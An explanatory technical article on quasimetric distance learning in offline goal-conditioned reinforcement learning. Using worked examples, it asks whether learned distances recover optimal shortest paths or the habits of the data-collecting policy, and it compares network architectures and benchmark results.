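# Quasimetric value learning: does it recover optimal goal distances, or the habits of the policy that collected the data?

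## Goal distances and the question of whose behaviour they measure

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns from experience how to act. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent gets a different goal each time, such as reaching a corner of a maze or arranging blocks in a particular way. One way to handle many goals is to learn a distance, a function that takes any state and any goal and returns how far the goal is from the state, usually in time steps. An agent with an accurate distance can head for any goal by taking whichever action leaves it closest.

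How long it takes to reach a goal depends on who is travelling. An agent that learns from recordings of somebody else's trips may learn a distance that reflects how long those trips took, when it needs to know how short a trip could be. *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations* (Myers, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) treats which policy a learned distance reflects as a key choice. Quasimetric methods build some of the geometry of shortest paths into the distance itself, in the hope of recovering shortest-path distances from recordings that contain few shortest paths. Researchers disagree about what else these methods need.

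### States, policies and values

A state is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the position and velocity of a car. At each time step the agent picks an action and the environment moves to a next state, perhaps with some randomness. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. This is the Markov property, which a later proof uses. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, written π(a | s, g), which is the probability of taking action a in state s when the goal is g.

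In the offline setting, the agent has a fixed set of recorded trajectories and cannot try out actions itself. The behaviour policy is the rule, or mixture of rules, that chose the recorded actions. It might be a person, a hand-written controller or a random number generator, and it need not have been trying to reach any of the goals the agent will face later. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) sets up the problem with recordings that contain states and actions but no rewards, and treats every state as a possible goal.

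A goal-conditioned value function scores how well a policy reaches a goal from a given state. In the version that Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, use, the agent earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 shrinks that reward for every step taken:

V^π(s, g) = E[γ^T], where T is the number of steps until the policy π first reaches g from s.

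With γ = 0.9, arriving after three steps is worth 0.729, after five about 0.590, and never arriving is worth 0. In a deterministic environment, the best achievable value V* and the smallest number of steps d* determine each other, since V* = γ^(d*) and d* = log_γ V*.

If a policy might never reach the goal, its expected number of steps is infinite, but its discounted value is still finite. Discounting does give short trips slightly more weight. An even mixture of three-step and five-step trips has a value of about 0.660 at γ = 0.9, which converts back to 3.95 steps, while the true average is 4. Plain step counts are easier to follow, so the example below uses them.

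### Two trips and four answers

The behaviour distance from a state to a goal is the cost of getting there when actions are chosen as the behaviour policy chose them. The optimal distance is the lowest expected cost that any policy can achieve. Imagine a small network of one-way streets in which each arrow takes one step, and suppose the recordings contain two trips:

A → B → D → E → C → G

F → B → C → G

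How far is it from A to G?

| What the distance measures | Working | Steps from A to G |
|---|---|---|
| The only recorded trip from A | count the arrows | 5 |
| A policy that copies the pooled choices at B | 1 + (4 + 2)/2 | 4 |
| The same, with trip one recorded nine times for each trip two | 1 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 | 4.8 |
| The best route, A → B → C → G | 1 + 1 + 1 | 3 |

The behaviour distance could reasonably be either 5 or 4. If two different drivers made the trips, the driver who starts at A always turns towards D at B, so the distance for that driver is 5. But recordings usually leave out who was driving and why. A single policy fitted to the pooled data turns towards D half the time and needs 4 steps on average.

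Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) analyse this difference between a mixture of policies and the single policy that imitates the pooled data in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning*. Overall, the two visit the same states equally often, with discounting. But from a particular state they can lead to different futures, and no amount of extra data removes this gap. In the street network, the pooled driver goes from F to D half the time, although no recorded trip does.

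The streets are the same as before, so the answer changed to 4.8 only because someone recorded one trip more often. The 3 stays the same as long as B → C appears in the data at all. As Jeon and Lee point out, a recorded route in an environment without randomness gives only an upper bound on the optimal distance. Trip one shows that five steps are enough to get from A to G, but a shorter route may exist.

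The definition of behaviour distance also matters. *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2019) uses the expected number of steps a policy takes between two states, given that it visits both in the same episode. That condition avoids infinite averages, but it also leaves out failed trips. Under the pooled policy, the distance from F to D is 2, even though half the trips from F never reach D.

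These errors matter when an agent acts on the distances. If a separate toll road leads from A to G in four steps, an agent that estimates the route through B at 5 steps, or 4.8, will take the toll road, even though the route through B takes only 3. If engineers use the distance as a reward for training a second agent, that agent will also learn to undervalue B. A related problem arises when a model is trained to score how well a state matches a goal, such as a line of text, and an agent is then rewarded with that score. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) notes that such scores may be sensitive to the training data and do not estimate the optimal cost. The error can't be detected from the distance alone, which is 5 whether a driver goes round by D and E out of habit or because the street from B to C is closed.

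### The triangle inequality, and why direction matters

Optimal distances have a property that recorded ones can lack. Write d*(s, g) for the optimal distance from s to g, and pick any third state w. Let the agent follow the best policy for reaching w and then, on arrival, switch to the best policy for reaching g. The first leg costs d*(s, w) on average. By the Markov property the second leg costs d*(w, g) on average, however the agent got to w. So the whole plan costs d*(s, w) + d*(w, g), or less if the agent happens to run into g on the way. This is only one of the available plans for getting from s to g, and the best plan cannot cost more than it does. Therefore

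d*(s, g) ≤ d*(s, w) + d*(w, g).

The plan to go through w depends on whether w has already been reached, while a policy as defined above depends only on the current state and the goal. This doesn't matter, because in a Markov environment the best memoryless policy does at least as well as any policy with a memory. The same argument works for discounted values, which multiply across the two legs instead of adding: V*(s, g) ≥ V*(s, w) · V*(w, g). It also holds when actions have random outcomes. Randomness still causes problems in practice, and Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024) warn in *Learning Temporal Distances* that simply defining distance as the time to reach a goal fails when outcomes are random.

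The proof applies only to the best policy. For an arbitrary policy the inequality can fail, and Wang and colleagues give a counterexample with three states in a loop. Their policy steps forward when its goal is the next state, but stays put forever when its goal is two states along. The distance for each leg is then 1, but the distance for the whole journey is infinite.

Ordinary geometric distance also obeys the triangle inequality, but it is the same in both directions, and travel time often differs by direction. A car on a hill is the standard example. It can roll down with little more than gravity, but it must build up speed to climb, so the distance from the bottom to the top is longer than the distance back. The difference is greater in the street network, where A to G takes three steps and the recordings contain no route back.

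A quasimetric is a distance that may differ by direction. It is never negative, it is zero from a point to itself, and it obeys the triangle inequality. Wang and colleagues prove that every optimal distance is a quasimetric and that every quasimetric is the optimal distance of some environment. Restricting a learner to quasimetrics, for example by using a network that satisfies the triangle inequality by construction, therefore does not rule out any possible optimal distance.

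Wang and colleagues also measured how much it helps to let distance depend on direction. Their method, Quasimetric RL, learns distances by spreading states apart as far as the observed costs allow. They ran it with an asymmetric distance and again with a symmetric one, using data from a random policy in MountainCar, a task in which a simulated car has to get up a hill. For reaching the top of the hill, both versions scored about 96 on a scale where an agent with full knowledge of the dynamics scores 100. Across nine varied goals, the asymmetric version scored about 86 and the symmetric one about 73. Testing on a single goal can therefore miss the disadvantage of a symmetric distance.

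### Learning from whole trips or from single steps

Monte Carlo estimation learns from complete outcomes. When a recording shows that the trip from s to g took T steps, the learner nudges its estimate towards T:

d(s, g) ← d(s, g) + α [T − d(s, g)],

where α sets the size of the nudge. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto illustrate the rule in their textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* with a commuter who leaves the highway expecting 15 more minutes, gets stuck behind a slow truck and arrives after 23. The error is eight minutes, so with α = 1/2 the estimate goes up by four, and this can happen only once the commuter is home. On the two trips, Monte Carlo estimation gives 5 for A and the average of 4 and 2, which is 3, for B. Those answers do not fit together. A is one step from B, B is supposedly three steps from G, and yet A is supposedly five steps from G, which breaks the triangle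 inequality. More copies of the same two trips will not repair it. Something similar shows up in MountainCar, where Wang and colleagues tested contrastive learning, a Monte Carlo approach that trains a score to tell a trajectory's true future states from randomly drawn ones. The values it learned mostly resembled those of the random driver who had produced the data.

Temporal-difference (TD) learning uses one step of experience plus the learner's own estimate of the rest:

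d(s, g) ← d(s, g) + α [1 + d(s′, g) − d(s, g)],

where s′ is the next state. Leaning on one's own estimates in this way is known as bootstrapping, and as *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, it lets a learner update at every step without waiting for the episode to end. Ten minutes after leaving the highway the commuter is behind the truck and expects ten more. That makes 20 minutes against the original 15, so the commuter can raise the estimate by two and a half minutes on the spot. On the two trips, TD learning lets what happened on trip two reach A by way of B. If the learner averages over the recorded next states, B comes out at 3 and A at 4, the pooled behaviour distance. If it takes the best next state instead, B comes out at 2 and A at 3. The averaging rule goes by the name SARSA and the best-choice rule is Q-learning. TD learning as such therefore does not settle whose distance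 the agent gets, and the choice between average and best does most of the work.

The usual argument for TD learning is that it allows stitching, which means joining parts of separate trips into a route that nobody recorded, and the usual argument against it is that errors spread. Jeon and Lee describe how picking the best among noisy estimates favours those that are too optimistic, and how repeated updates then pass those errors along to longer and longer routes. Monte Carlo estimates avoid this because their targets are real outcomes. Myers and colleagues (2025) observe that Monte Carlo methods, despite estimating the wrong distance, often beat their Q-learning counterparts, so it remains unclear which of the two errors does more damage.

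The street network favours TD learning in one respect, because the two trips meet at B. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025), in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, point out that trajectories in realistic tasks hardly ever cross, much as a fly in an empty room crosses its own path far less often than an ant on a sheet of paper. A learner then has to recognise that two states are similar, and a neural network may do some of that whether it is trained with TD or Monte Carlo. They tested this with agents that carry boxes around a grid. When the test required moving more boxes than training had, Monte Carlo methods often did about as well as TD methods. When training covered moves between adjacent quarters of the board and the test required a diagonal move, performance fell quickly as the number of boxes grew, and even TD methods could fail. Overall,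 TD learning was slightly better at stitching, but the size of the network mattered more than the learning rule. The Monte Carlo estimate of 5 for A is therefore what a lookup table would return, and a large network might give a different value.

### OGBench

Much of the evidence on these methods comes from OGBench, the benchmark that Park and colleagues built for offline goal-reaching. It has 8 types of environment and 85 datasets, with reference versions of six learning methods. Earlier benchmarks had mostly deterministic tasks, and researchers often scored their agents on a single goal. The new tasks include a robot arm that stacks cubes or solves button puzzles, and a drawing game with unpredictable materials, but the mazes bear most directly on distances. The agent in them is a simple point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid with 21 joints to control. The mazes come in medium, large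 and giant sizes, and up to three kinds of recording go with them:

- *Navigate* data come from a noisy expert that travels to one randomly chosen goal after another.
- *Stitch* data contain only short trips of at most four maze cells, so that an agent may have to combine up to eight of them to finish a task.
- *Explore* data come from a controller that receives a new random direction every ten steps, with a lot of added noise. They cover the maze well and contain almost no sensible trips.

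According to *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning* (2025), each navigate or stitch dataset for the point mazes holds a million transitions, divided into trajectories of 1,000 steps for navigate and 200 for stitch. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025) reports that in the giant ant maze the goal can be 30 blocks from the start, while no stitch trajectory covers more than four. Even if every recorded trip were the shortest possible, an agent would still have to combine trips to reach goals that no single trip connects to the start. Park and colleagues call this goal stitching. The journey from F to E in the street network is an example.

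A fourth maze, *teleport*, adds randomness. It is as big as the large maze and contains black holes that send the agent to one of three white holes at random. One of the white holes is a dead end. An agent that learns only from the lucky jumps will treat the black holes as shortcuts when it should learn to avoid them.

Each OGBench task has five fixed start-goal pairs, and an agent's score is its average success rate across them. The benchmark does not check the learned distances, so an agent can score well with badly wrong distances as long as they rank the available actions correctly.

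## Networks that satisfy the triangle inequality by construction

The simplest way to learn a distance is to train an ordinary neural network to output a number given a state and a goal. Such a network can violate the triangle inequality, for example by returning 1 for A to B, 2 for B to G and 5 for A to G. Training could include a penalty for each violation, but the inequality applies to every triple of states, and a thousand states make a billion triples. *An Inductive Bias for Distances* (Pitis, Chan and colleagues, 2020) points out that such a penalty can require a lot of computation and doesn't guarantee that the network will satisfy the inequality.

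The alternative is to split the network into two parts. An encoder f, which can be any neural network, turns each state into a vector, meaning a list of numbers. A formula known as the head then takes two vectors and returns a distance:

d(s, g) = d_head(f(s), f(g)).

If the head satisfies the triangle inequality for all vectors, it satisfies it for f(s), f(w) and f(g), whatever the encoder does. The inequality therefore holds before training starts, even for states absent from the training data. According to *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025), this removes from the learning problem the constraint that takes the most computation to enforce. If such a network outputs 1 for A to B and 2 for B to G, it cannot output more than 3 for A to G, even though the data contains no trip from A to G. The training objective determines whether the network learns those first two distances.

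### Why straight-line distance is not enough

The obvious head is the Euclidean distance between two vectors. It is symmetric, so it gives the same number for a trip and its reverse. If the car on the hill needs three steps down and nine back up, the number with the smallest squared error is 6, which is three steps off each way. A larger encoder does not help. On a one-way street with no route back, no single number is roughly right for both directions. Pitis and colleagues found that Euclidean distance could not solve small grid worlds where distances depend on direction.

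Pitis and colleagues show that Euclidean distance is too restrictive even for symmetric travel times, using four points like the corners of a square block with two-way streets. The north and south corners are two steps apart, and the east and west corners are each one step from both. In Euclidean space, a point one unit from each end of a two-unit line must be its midpoint. East and west would therefore have to be at the same point, however many dimensions the vectors have, although they are actually two steps apart. Both of Pitis and colleagues' own designs fitted the four points with two-dimensional vectors.

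### Deep Norm and Wide Norm

Pitis and colleagues apply the head to the difference between two vectors, x = f(g) − f(s). The distance is ‖x‖, where ‖·‖ is a learned measure of length that may differ between x and −x. A detour through w splits the difference into two parts:

f(g) − f(s) = [f(w) − f(s)] + [f(g) − f(w)].

The triangle inequality therefore holds whenever ‖a + b‖ ≤ ‖a‖ + ‖b‖. Convexity and positive homogeneity together guarantee this. Convexity gives ‖½a + ½b‖ ≤ ½‖a‖ + ½‖b‖. With positive homogeneity, doubling a vector doubles its length, so multiplying both sides by two gives the first inequality.

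Deep Norm has both properties because its designers restrict an ordinary multi-layer network. Layer i computes

h_i = g_i(W_i h_{i−1} + U_i x), with h_0 = 0.

The matrix U_i can contain any numbers, W_i cannot contain negative ones, and there are no constant terms. The function g_i must be convex, never decrease and scale with its input. An example is relu(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer must also return non-negative numbers. Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*, noticed that the original formula could produce negative distances and fixed it by ending with a relu.

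Wide Norm places many simple lengths side by side and combines them:

‖x‖ = maxmean_i ‖W_i relu(x :: −x)‖₂, where maxmean = α · maximum + (1 − α) · mean.

The symbol :: joins two vectors end to end, so relu(x :: −x) keeps the positive and negative parts of x in separate entries. If x is the single number 2, the result is (2, 0), and if x is −2, it is (0, 2). Weights of 1 and 3 on the two entries then give a distance of 2 one way and 6 the other. With nonnegative weights, each component obeys the triangle inequality, and so do maxima and averages of the components.

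Wide Norm is faster to compute than Deep Norm. Pitis and colleagues computed all pairwise distances among 2,048 vectors in about 1 millisecond with Euclidean distance, 2.4 milliseconds with a small Wide Norm and 293 milliseconds with a two-layer Deep Norm.

### Poisson and interval embeddings

Wang and Isola (2022), in *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics*, start from the simplest quasimetrics of all, in which every trip costs either 0 or 1. Their Poisson Quasimetric Embedding arranges each vector as a grid of numbers u_ij. Its simpler version computes

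d(u, v) = Σ_i α_i [1 − exp(−Σ_j (u_ij − v_ij)₊)],

where (z)₊ means max(0, z) and the weights α_i are not negative.

The name comes from the Poisson process, a standard model of points scattered at random. For a given row i, the process scatters points along a separate number line for each column j. The distance from u to v is 1 if, on any line where u_ij is above v_ij, a point falls between the two. Otherwise it is 0. A stretch of length L contains no point with probability exp(−L), so the square bracket is the average distance. If the direct distance from u to w is 1, then on some line where u is above w, a point falls between them. If that point is above v, the distance from u to v is 1, and if it is below v, the distance from v to w is 1. A detour through v is therefore never shorter than the direct trip for any scatter of points, so it is never shorter on average.

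The drawback is that the bracket can never exceed 1. Once two vectors are far apart, moving them further hardly changes the output, and the training algorithm gets almost no signal about what to adjust. In their interval paper, Wang and Isola replace the probability by a length. Each row of an Interval Quasimetric Embedding (IQE) contributes

d_i(u, v) = total length covered by the intervals from u_ij to max(u_ij, v_ij), over all j.

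An interval has positive length only where v_ij exceeds u_ij, and overlapping parts count once. The Poisson formula counts movement in the opposite direction, but this makes no difference because the encoder can flip the signs. The full distance is either the sum of the row lengths (IQE-sum) or their maxmean (IQE-maxmean).

For example, let u have the rows (0, 1, 4) and (0, 2, 5), and let v have the rows (2, 3, 3) and (1, 2, 6).

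| | From u to v | From v to u |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 to 2 and 1 to 3 cover 0 to 3: length 3 | 3 to 4: length 1 |
| Row 2 | 0 to 1 and 5 to 6: length 2 | nothing: length 0 |
| IQE-sum | 3 + 2 = 5 | 1 + 0 = 1 |
| IQE-maxmean, α = ½ | ½ · 3 + ½ · 2.5 = 2.75 | ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.5 = 0.75 |

The triangle inequality holds for the same reason as before. Any point on the line covered by the direct trip from u to w is also covered by at least one leg of the detour through v, so the two legs together are at least as long as the direct trip. Doubling all the coordinates doubles the distance, which is not true of the Poisson version. The IQE-sum head has no trainable parameters, and the IQE-maxmean head has only α.

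### Metric Residual Networks

Liu, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Metric Residual Networks for Sample Efficient Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, add a symmetric distance and a one-way correction:

d(x, y) = ‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖₂ + max_i (h_i(x) − h_i(y))₊.

Here φ and h are separate networks. The first term is Euclidean distance, which obeys the triangle inequality. The second term obeys it too, because the change in h_i from x to z is the change from x to y plus the change from y to z, and the positive part of a sum is never more than the sum of the positive parts. Liu and colleagues expect the symmetric first term to speed up learning and the one-way second term to make the result accurate. Wang and Isola found that the original formula squared the symmetric term, which breaks the inequality. For points at 0, 1 and 2 on a line, the squared distance from end to end is 4, but the squared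 distances for the two halves add up to 2. A later version of Liu and colleagues' paper omits the square.

Papers that use this architecture do not agree on the formula. Myers and colleagues, in the paper that introduces a method called Temporal Metric Distillation, cut each vector into K blocks and average the largest positive difference in each:

d(x, y) = (1/K) Σ_k max_m (x_km − y_km)₊.

This network has no symmetric term, whereas *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng, Myers and colleagues, 2025) adds one, the Euclidean length ‖x_k − y_k‖₂, in every block. Both papers call their network a Metric Residual Network.

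The difference affects how asymmetric the distances can be. The largest positive difference in a block is never more than the Euclidean length of the whole block. If both terms use the same coordinates, as in the formula that Zheng and colleagues print, the distance one way can therefore be at most twice the distance back, which rules out the car that needs three steps down and nine up. The original design doesn't have this limit, because φ can be constant while h varies, and neither would an implementation that gives the two terms separate coordinates. Without the symmetric term, the distance can be zero one way and large the other. This suits Temporal Metric Distillation, which requires certain one-way distances to be exactly zero.

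### What these networks can represent

A head that is too restrictive would rule out the right answer along with the wrong ones, as Euclidean distance does. Most of the heads above avoid this, and the reason is a short construction. Let the vector for each state list its distances to every state z, and let the head take the largest positive difference:

d(x, y) = max_z (d(x, z) − d(y, z))₊.

By the triangle inequality, d(x, z) − d(y, z) is at most d(x, y) for every z. The two are equal when z = y, because the distance from y to itself is zero.

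Liu and colleagues use this to prove that a Metric Residual Network with enough coordinates can approximate any continuous quasimetric on a compact (roughly, closed and bounded) set of states arbitrarily closely. Their proof sets the symmetric term to zero, so in principle the result holds without that term. Wang and Isola prove the same for IQE-maxmean and show that the approximation can be exact when the number of states is finite.

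The Poisson version has a weaker guarantee. It limits distortion, which is the worst overestimate, as a ratio, multiplied by the worst underestimate. For n states, some encoder keeps the distortion to the order of t log² n, where t is the treewidth, a measure of how far the network of routes is from being a tree. *Quasimetric embeddings and their applications* (2016) proves that weighted averages of 0–1 quasimetrics must distort certain n-point quasimetrics by at least the order of n^(1/7) / log^(4/7) n. Poisson embeddings are scaled averages of this kind. So is IQE-sum, since a covered length is the sum of a 0-or-1 value along the line. IQE-maxmean avoids the bound because it can take a maximum.

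Papers disagree about what Deep Norm and Wide Norm can approximate. Pitis and colleagues proved that both can approximate any asymmetric length on vectors. Wang and Isola, in the Poisson paper, and Liu and colleagues then concluded that neither can approximate quasimetrics in general, because many quasimetrics do not come from such a length. Wang and Isola reversed this conclusion in the interval paper. The largest positive difference is itself an asymmetric length, so with an unconstrained encoder both architectures can do whatever the construction above does.

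All of these theorems assume finite distances, so in practice pairs of states with no route between them need a capped distance. The theorems also guarantee only that a suitable encoder exists. The construction requires the true distances, which the agent is trying to learn.

### Where unconstrained networks fail

Wang and Isola's Poisson paper also contains the main negative result about ordinary networks. They train models on eight of the nine ordered pairs of three points. The triangle inequality requires the missing distance to be between 28 and 31. Over 100 runs, an unconstrained network fitted the eight training distances well but often violated the inequality badly on the ninth. Euclidean vectors could not fit even the training pairs, while the Poisson embedding fitted them and consistently predicted a ninth distance within the permitted range.

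An ordinary network takes the state and the goal concatenated as one input, and nothing in that input indicates that y in the first position and y in the second are the same place. The general argument relies on this. It compares two training sets that both contain d(x, z) = 100 and d(w, z) = 1.

- The first adds d(x, y) = 1 and d(y, w′) = 1. Since x is 100 from z and only 1 from y, the distance from y to z must be at least 99.
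- The second adds d(x, y′) = 1 and d(y, w) = 1. Now y can reach z through w, so the distance is at most 2.

The two sets differ only by swapping y with y′ and w with w′ in the second position. If the states are arbitrary labels with no informative features, many learning algorithms will swap their predictions in the same way. The pair (y, z) has z in the second position, so the swap leaves it unchanged. Such an algorithm therefore makes the same prediction for (y, z) from both sets, and that prediction must be badly wrong for at least one of them.

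Wang and Isola build a theorem from many copies of this pattern. It covers nearest-neighbour prediction, one form of linear regression, and very wide networks in the "neural tangent kernel" regime, where training barely moves the weights. For any error factor, however large, there are quasimetrics on n states for which the trained predictor fails with probability approaching at least one half. It either returns a negative distance, or it distorts the training distances or breaks the triangle inequality by at least that factor. The training pairs must be a uniform random sample. As n grows, the observed share of all pairs must shrink more slowly than n^(−1/2), and the missing share more slowly than n^(−1/3). Observing half of the pairs satisfies both conditions.

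This is a worst-case result, and Wang and Isola leave the average case open. Real states usually have informative features, such as coordinates, and practical networks do change their weights substantially during training. The theorem is a good reason not to expect an ordinary network to learn to satisfy the triangle inequality on its own, but it doesn't predict how badly one will do on a given task.

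### How the architectures compare

On real data the gap is smaller than the theorem might suggest. In the interval paper, Wang and Isola trained each architecture on link distances between web pages, using a graph of 685,230 pages and 2.5 million training pairs. They then measured errors on separate pairs:

| Architecture | Squared error on discounted distances (× 10⁻³) | Average error on reachable pairs (links) |
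|---|---|---|
| IQE-sum | 1.08 | 1.30 |
| IQE-maxmean | 1.49 | 1.33 |
| Unconstrained, with triangle penalty | 2.81 | 2.21 |
| Poisson embedding | 2.92 | 1.66 |
| Unconstrained | 3.09 | 2.12 |
| Wide Norm | 3.53 | 1.77 |
| Deep Norm (corrected) | 4.76 | 2.04 |
| Metric Residual Network (corrected) | 6.88 | 2.51 |
| Best symmetric distance | 17.60 | 7.54 |

The symmetric distance does much worse than the others, as expected on a graph of one-way links. But an unconstrained network beats three of the quasimetric architectures on the first measure and the Metric Residual Network on both, so obeying the triangle inequality evidently doesn't make a network accurate. Adding a penalty for violations makes little difference.

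The rankings also change with the task. Liu and colleagues compared architectures on 12 simulated robot-arm and robot-hand tasks, where the agent gathered its own experience, and the Metric Residual Network matched or beat every alternative on all of them. When Wang and Isola used their networks for offline Q-learning in a grid with one-way doors, IQE-maxmean did much better than IQE-sum, although IQE-sum had won on the web graph. They suspect that taking a maximum pushes the network towards larger, more conservative distances. Both teams found that their own design performed best.

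*Latent Representation Alignment for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Kang, Kim and Oh, 2026) separates the effect of the architecture from that of the learning rule by swapping the networks of two methods. GCIVL is a TD method that normally uses an ordinary network, and Quasimetric RL, the method of Wang and colleagues that spreads states apart, normally uses IQE. In an ant maze, GCIVL with an ordinary network gave high values to states that were near the goal in a straight line but on the other side of a wall. Replacing the network with IQE reduced this error, and giving Quasimetric RL an ordinary network made its training fail. In the maze, then, much of the benefit that might have been credited to the objective came from the architecture.

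The advantage did not carry over to robot manipulation. There IQE tended to make GCIVL worse than an ordinary network did, and Quasimetric RL almost never succeeded with either network. Kang and colleagues then tried an architecture that is not a quasimetric at all, the Latent Alignment Network:

d(s, g) = ‖φ_S(s) − φ_G(g)‖₂.

This network uses Euclidean distance with separate encoders for states and goals. The distance can therefore differ by direction, the distance from a state to itself can be nonzero, and the triangle inequality can fail. In GCIVL, this network outperformed IQE, the Metric Residual Network, a single-encoder Euclidean distance and an ordinary network across four datasets.

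Kang and colleagues argue that only the final, optimal distance has to be a quasimetric, and that forcing the intermediate estimates to be quasimetrics too can hinder training. Their result challenges the idea that the triangle inequality is what makes these networks useful, but it is based on one learning rule and on success rates, not on the accuracy of the learned distances.

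## What the triangle inequality alone leaves undecided

Every optimal distance obeys the triangle inequality, so a learned distance that breaks it cannot be optimal. But a distance can obey the inequality without being optimal, so building the inequality into a network and fitting the network to any recordings does not guarantee that it will learn the shortest paths. For example, the average travel times of an agent that wanders at random also obey the inequality, yet in a corridor ten steps long, the agent takes an average of 100 steps to get from one end to the other.

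Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, make a similar point about policies. They call a policy invariant to planning if it takes the same action for a distant goal as for a waypoint on the way there. When an optimal planner picks the waypoints, this property is "necessary but not sufficient" for optimality. For example, a policy that ignores its goal takes the same action for every waypoint, so it is invariant to any planner.

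### Every quasimetric is optimal somewhere

In an appendix, Wang and colleagues give a short proof that every quasimetric is the optimal distance of some environment. Given any quasimetric d, they construct an environment in which the agent can jump from any state s to any other state g, and the jump has length d(s, g). A route through a third state w has length d(s, w) + d(w, g), which is at least d(s, g) by the triangle inequality, and the same bound holds for routes with more stops. The shortest route from s to g therefore has length d(s, g).

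The costs have to be added without discounting. With γ = 0.9, two jumps of cost 1 total 1.9, less than a direct jump of cost 2, although Wang and colleagues write that the discount factor makes no difference.

The theorem means that the triangle inequality gives no information about which environment the agent is in. If d is a quasimetric, so are 2d and the square root of d. Setting the distance between every two different states to 1 also gives a quasimetric. Any weighted average of two quasimetrics is a quasimetric too, so if the behaviour distance happens to be one, a network can learn any weighted average of it and the optimal distance without violating the inequality.

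### Travel times under one fixed policy

The behaviour distance is a quasimetric if a single policy that ignores the goal produced the data. Under such a policy, the environment becomes a Markov chain, which moves from state to state with fixed probabilities. Let H(s, g) be the expected number of steps the chain takes to first reach g from s.

Start the chain at s and wait until it reaches w. This takes H(s, w) steps on average. Then keep waiting until it next reaches g. By the Markov property, this takes another H(w, g) steps on average, however the chain got to w. At the end of the wait the chain is at g, so its first visit to g happened then or earlier. Therefore

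H(s, g) ≤ H(s, w) + H(w, g).

If one of the times on the right is infinite, the inequality holds trivially. In the proof for optimal distances, the agent switched from the best plan for w to the best plan for g. Here the agent never switches, and the argument holds even if it acts badly.

The result is standard in probability theory. *Metric on state space of Markov chain* (2010) proves it by shrinking the chain to the three states concerned. *Hitting Time Quasi-metric and Its Forest Representation* (Chebotarev and Deza, 2018) adds that the two sides are equal exactly when every path from s to g passes through w. Both works assume that the chain can get from any state to any other.

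A shorter argument is that a fixed policy is the best policy in an environment that offers only one action per state, so its travel times are the optimal distances of that environment. Myers and colleagues use this step in their 2024 paper on temporal distances. Their successor distance from s to g is the log of the ratio of the discounted chance of being at g when starting from g to the same chance when starting from s. They define one version with a minimum over all policies and another for a process without choices, and prove that both are quasimetrics. For a fixed policy, the distance equals −log V^π(s, g), with V^π as defined earlier.

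A random walk shows how far apart the two distances can be. Number the positions in a corridor from 0 to n. At 0 the walker always steps to 1, and everywhere else it steps left or right with equal probability. Let h_k be the expected number of steps from k to k + 1. From 0 it is 1. From any later position, the walker takes one step, and half the time that step is to the left, after which it has to get back to k and try again:

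h_k = 1 + ½ (h_{k−1} + h_k), so h_k = h_{k−1} + 2 = 2k + 1.

Every path to n passes through all the positions in between, so these times add up: 1 + 3 + 5 + … + (2n − 1) = n². The best policy needs n steps. With n = 10, and a walker that also turns back at 10, the distances include these:

| Journey | Random walk | Best policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 25 | 5 |
| 5 to 10 | 75 | 5 |
| 0 to 10 | 100 | 10 |
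| 8 to 9 | 17 | 1 |
| 9 to 8 | 3 | 1 |

The random walker's distances even depend on direction, although the corridor is the same both ways. A quasimetric network can represent all of them exactly, and more recordings would only make the estimate of 100 more precise. So a contrastive estimate of a random driver's distances can satisfy the triangle inequality and still reflect the driver's habits rather than the optimal distances.

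These errors don't hurt an agent that only has to walk down the corridor, because the estimated distance to 10 still falls with each step to the right. As with the toll road, they matter once the agent has an alternative, such as a lift that takes 50 steps.

Myers and colleagues start from this problem in their paper on Temporal Metric Distillation. The triangle inequality holds for the distances that Monte Carlo methods learn as well as for optimal ones, so they look for a further property that only optimal distances have.

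### Policies that slow down for distant goals

Wang and colleagues, however, write that the values of a given policy "may not be a quasimetric". The two papers don't contradict each other, because they cover different kinds of policy. The proof for Markov chains assumes a policy that behaves the same way whatever the goal is. Wang and colleagues consider policies that take the goal as an input, and in their counterexample the policy never reaches the far goal.

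The inequality can also fail when the policy reaches every goal. For example, suppose an agent in a row of three states, s → w → g, can either move to the next state or wait at each step. If its goal is the next state, it moves at once, so going from s to w and from w to g takes one step each. If it is at s and its goal is g, it waits with probability 0.9 at every step, so it takes ten steps on average to reach w and one more to reach g. The average from s to g is therefore 11 steps, which exceeds the two-step total of the separate trips.

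- From s to w takes 1 step.
- From w to g takes 1 step.
- From s to g takes 11 steps.

The proof fails at the first leg, from s to w. The agent takes ten steps to reach w on its way to g, but the distance from s to w is measured on trips that had w as their goal. That distance therefore comes from a different Markov chain than the distances from s to g and from w to g. Within either chain, the travel times do satisfy the triangle inequality.

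The recorded averages in the street network violate the triangle inequality for a similar reason, because the 5 steps from A to G come from one driver, while the 3 steps from B to G are an average over two drivers.

Valieva and Banerjee (2024), in *Quasimetric Value Functions with Dense Rewards*, consider Wang and colleagues' counterexample an extreme policy that is unlikely to turn up in training. They give a condition under which the values of a goal-conditioned policy do obey the inequality. They state it in terms of the policy's progress per step, compared with the optimal policy's. Rearranged, it says that for some positive number c, the policy's discounted cost exceeds the optimal cost by at least c and at most 2c, for every start and every goal. The inequality then follows in one line:

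d^π(s, g) ≤ d*(s, g) + 2c ≤ [d*(s, w) + c] + [d*(w, g) + c] ≤ d^π(s, w) + d^π(w, g).

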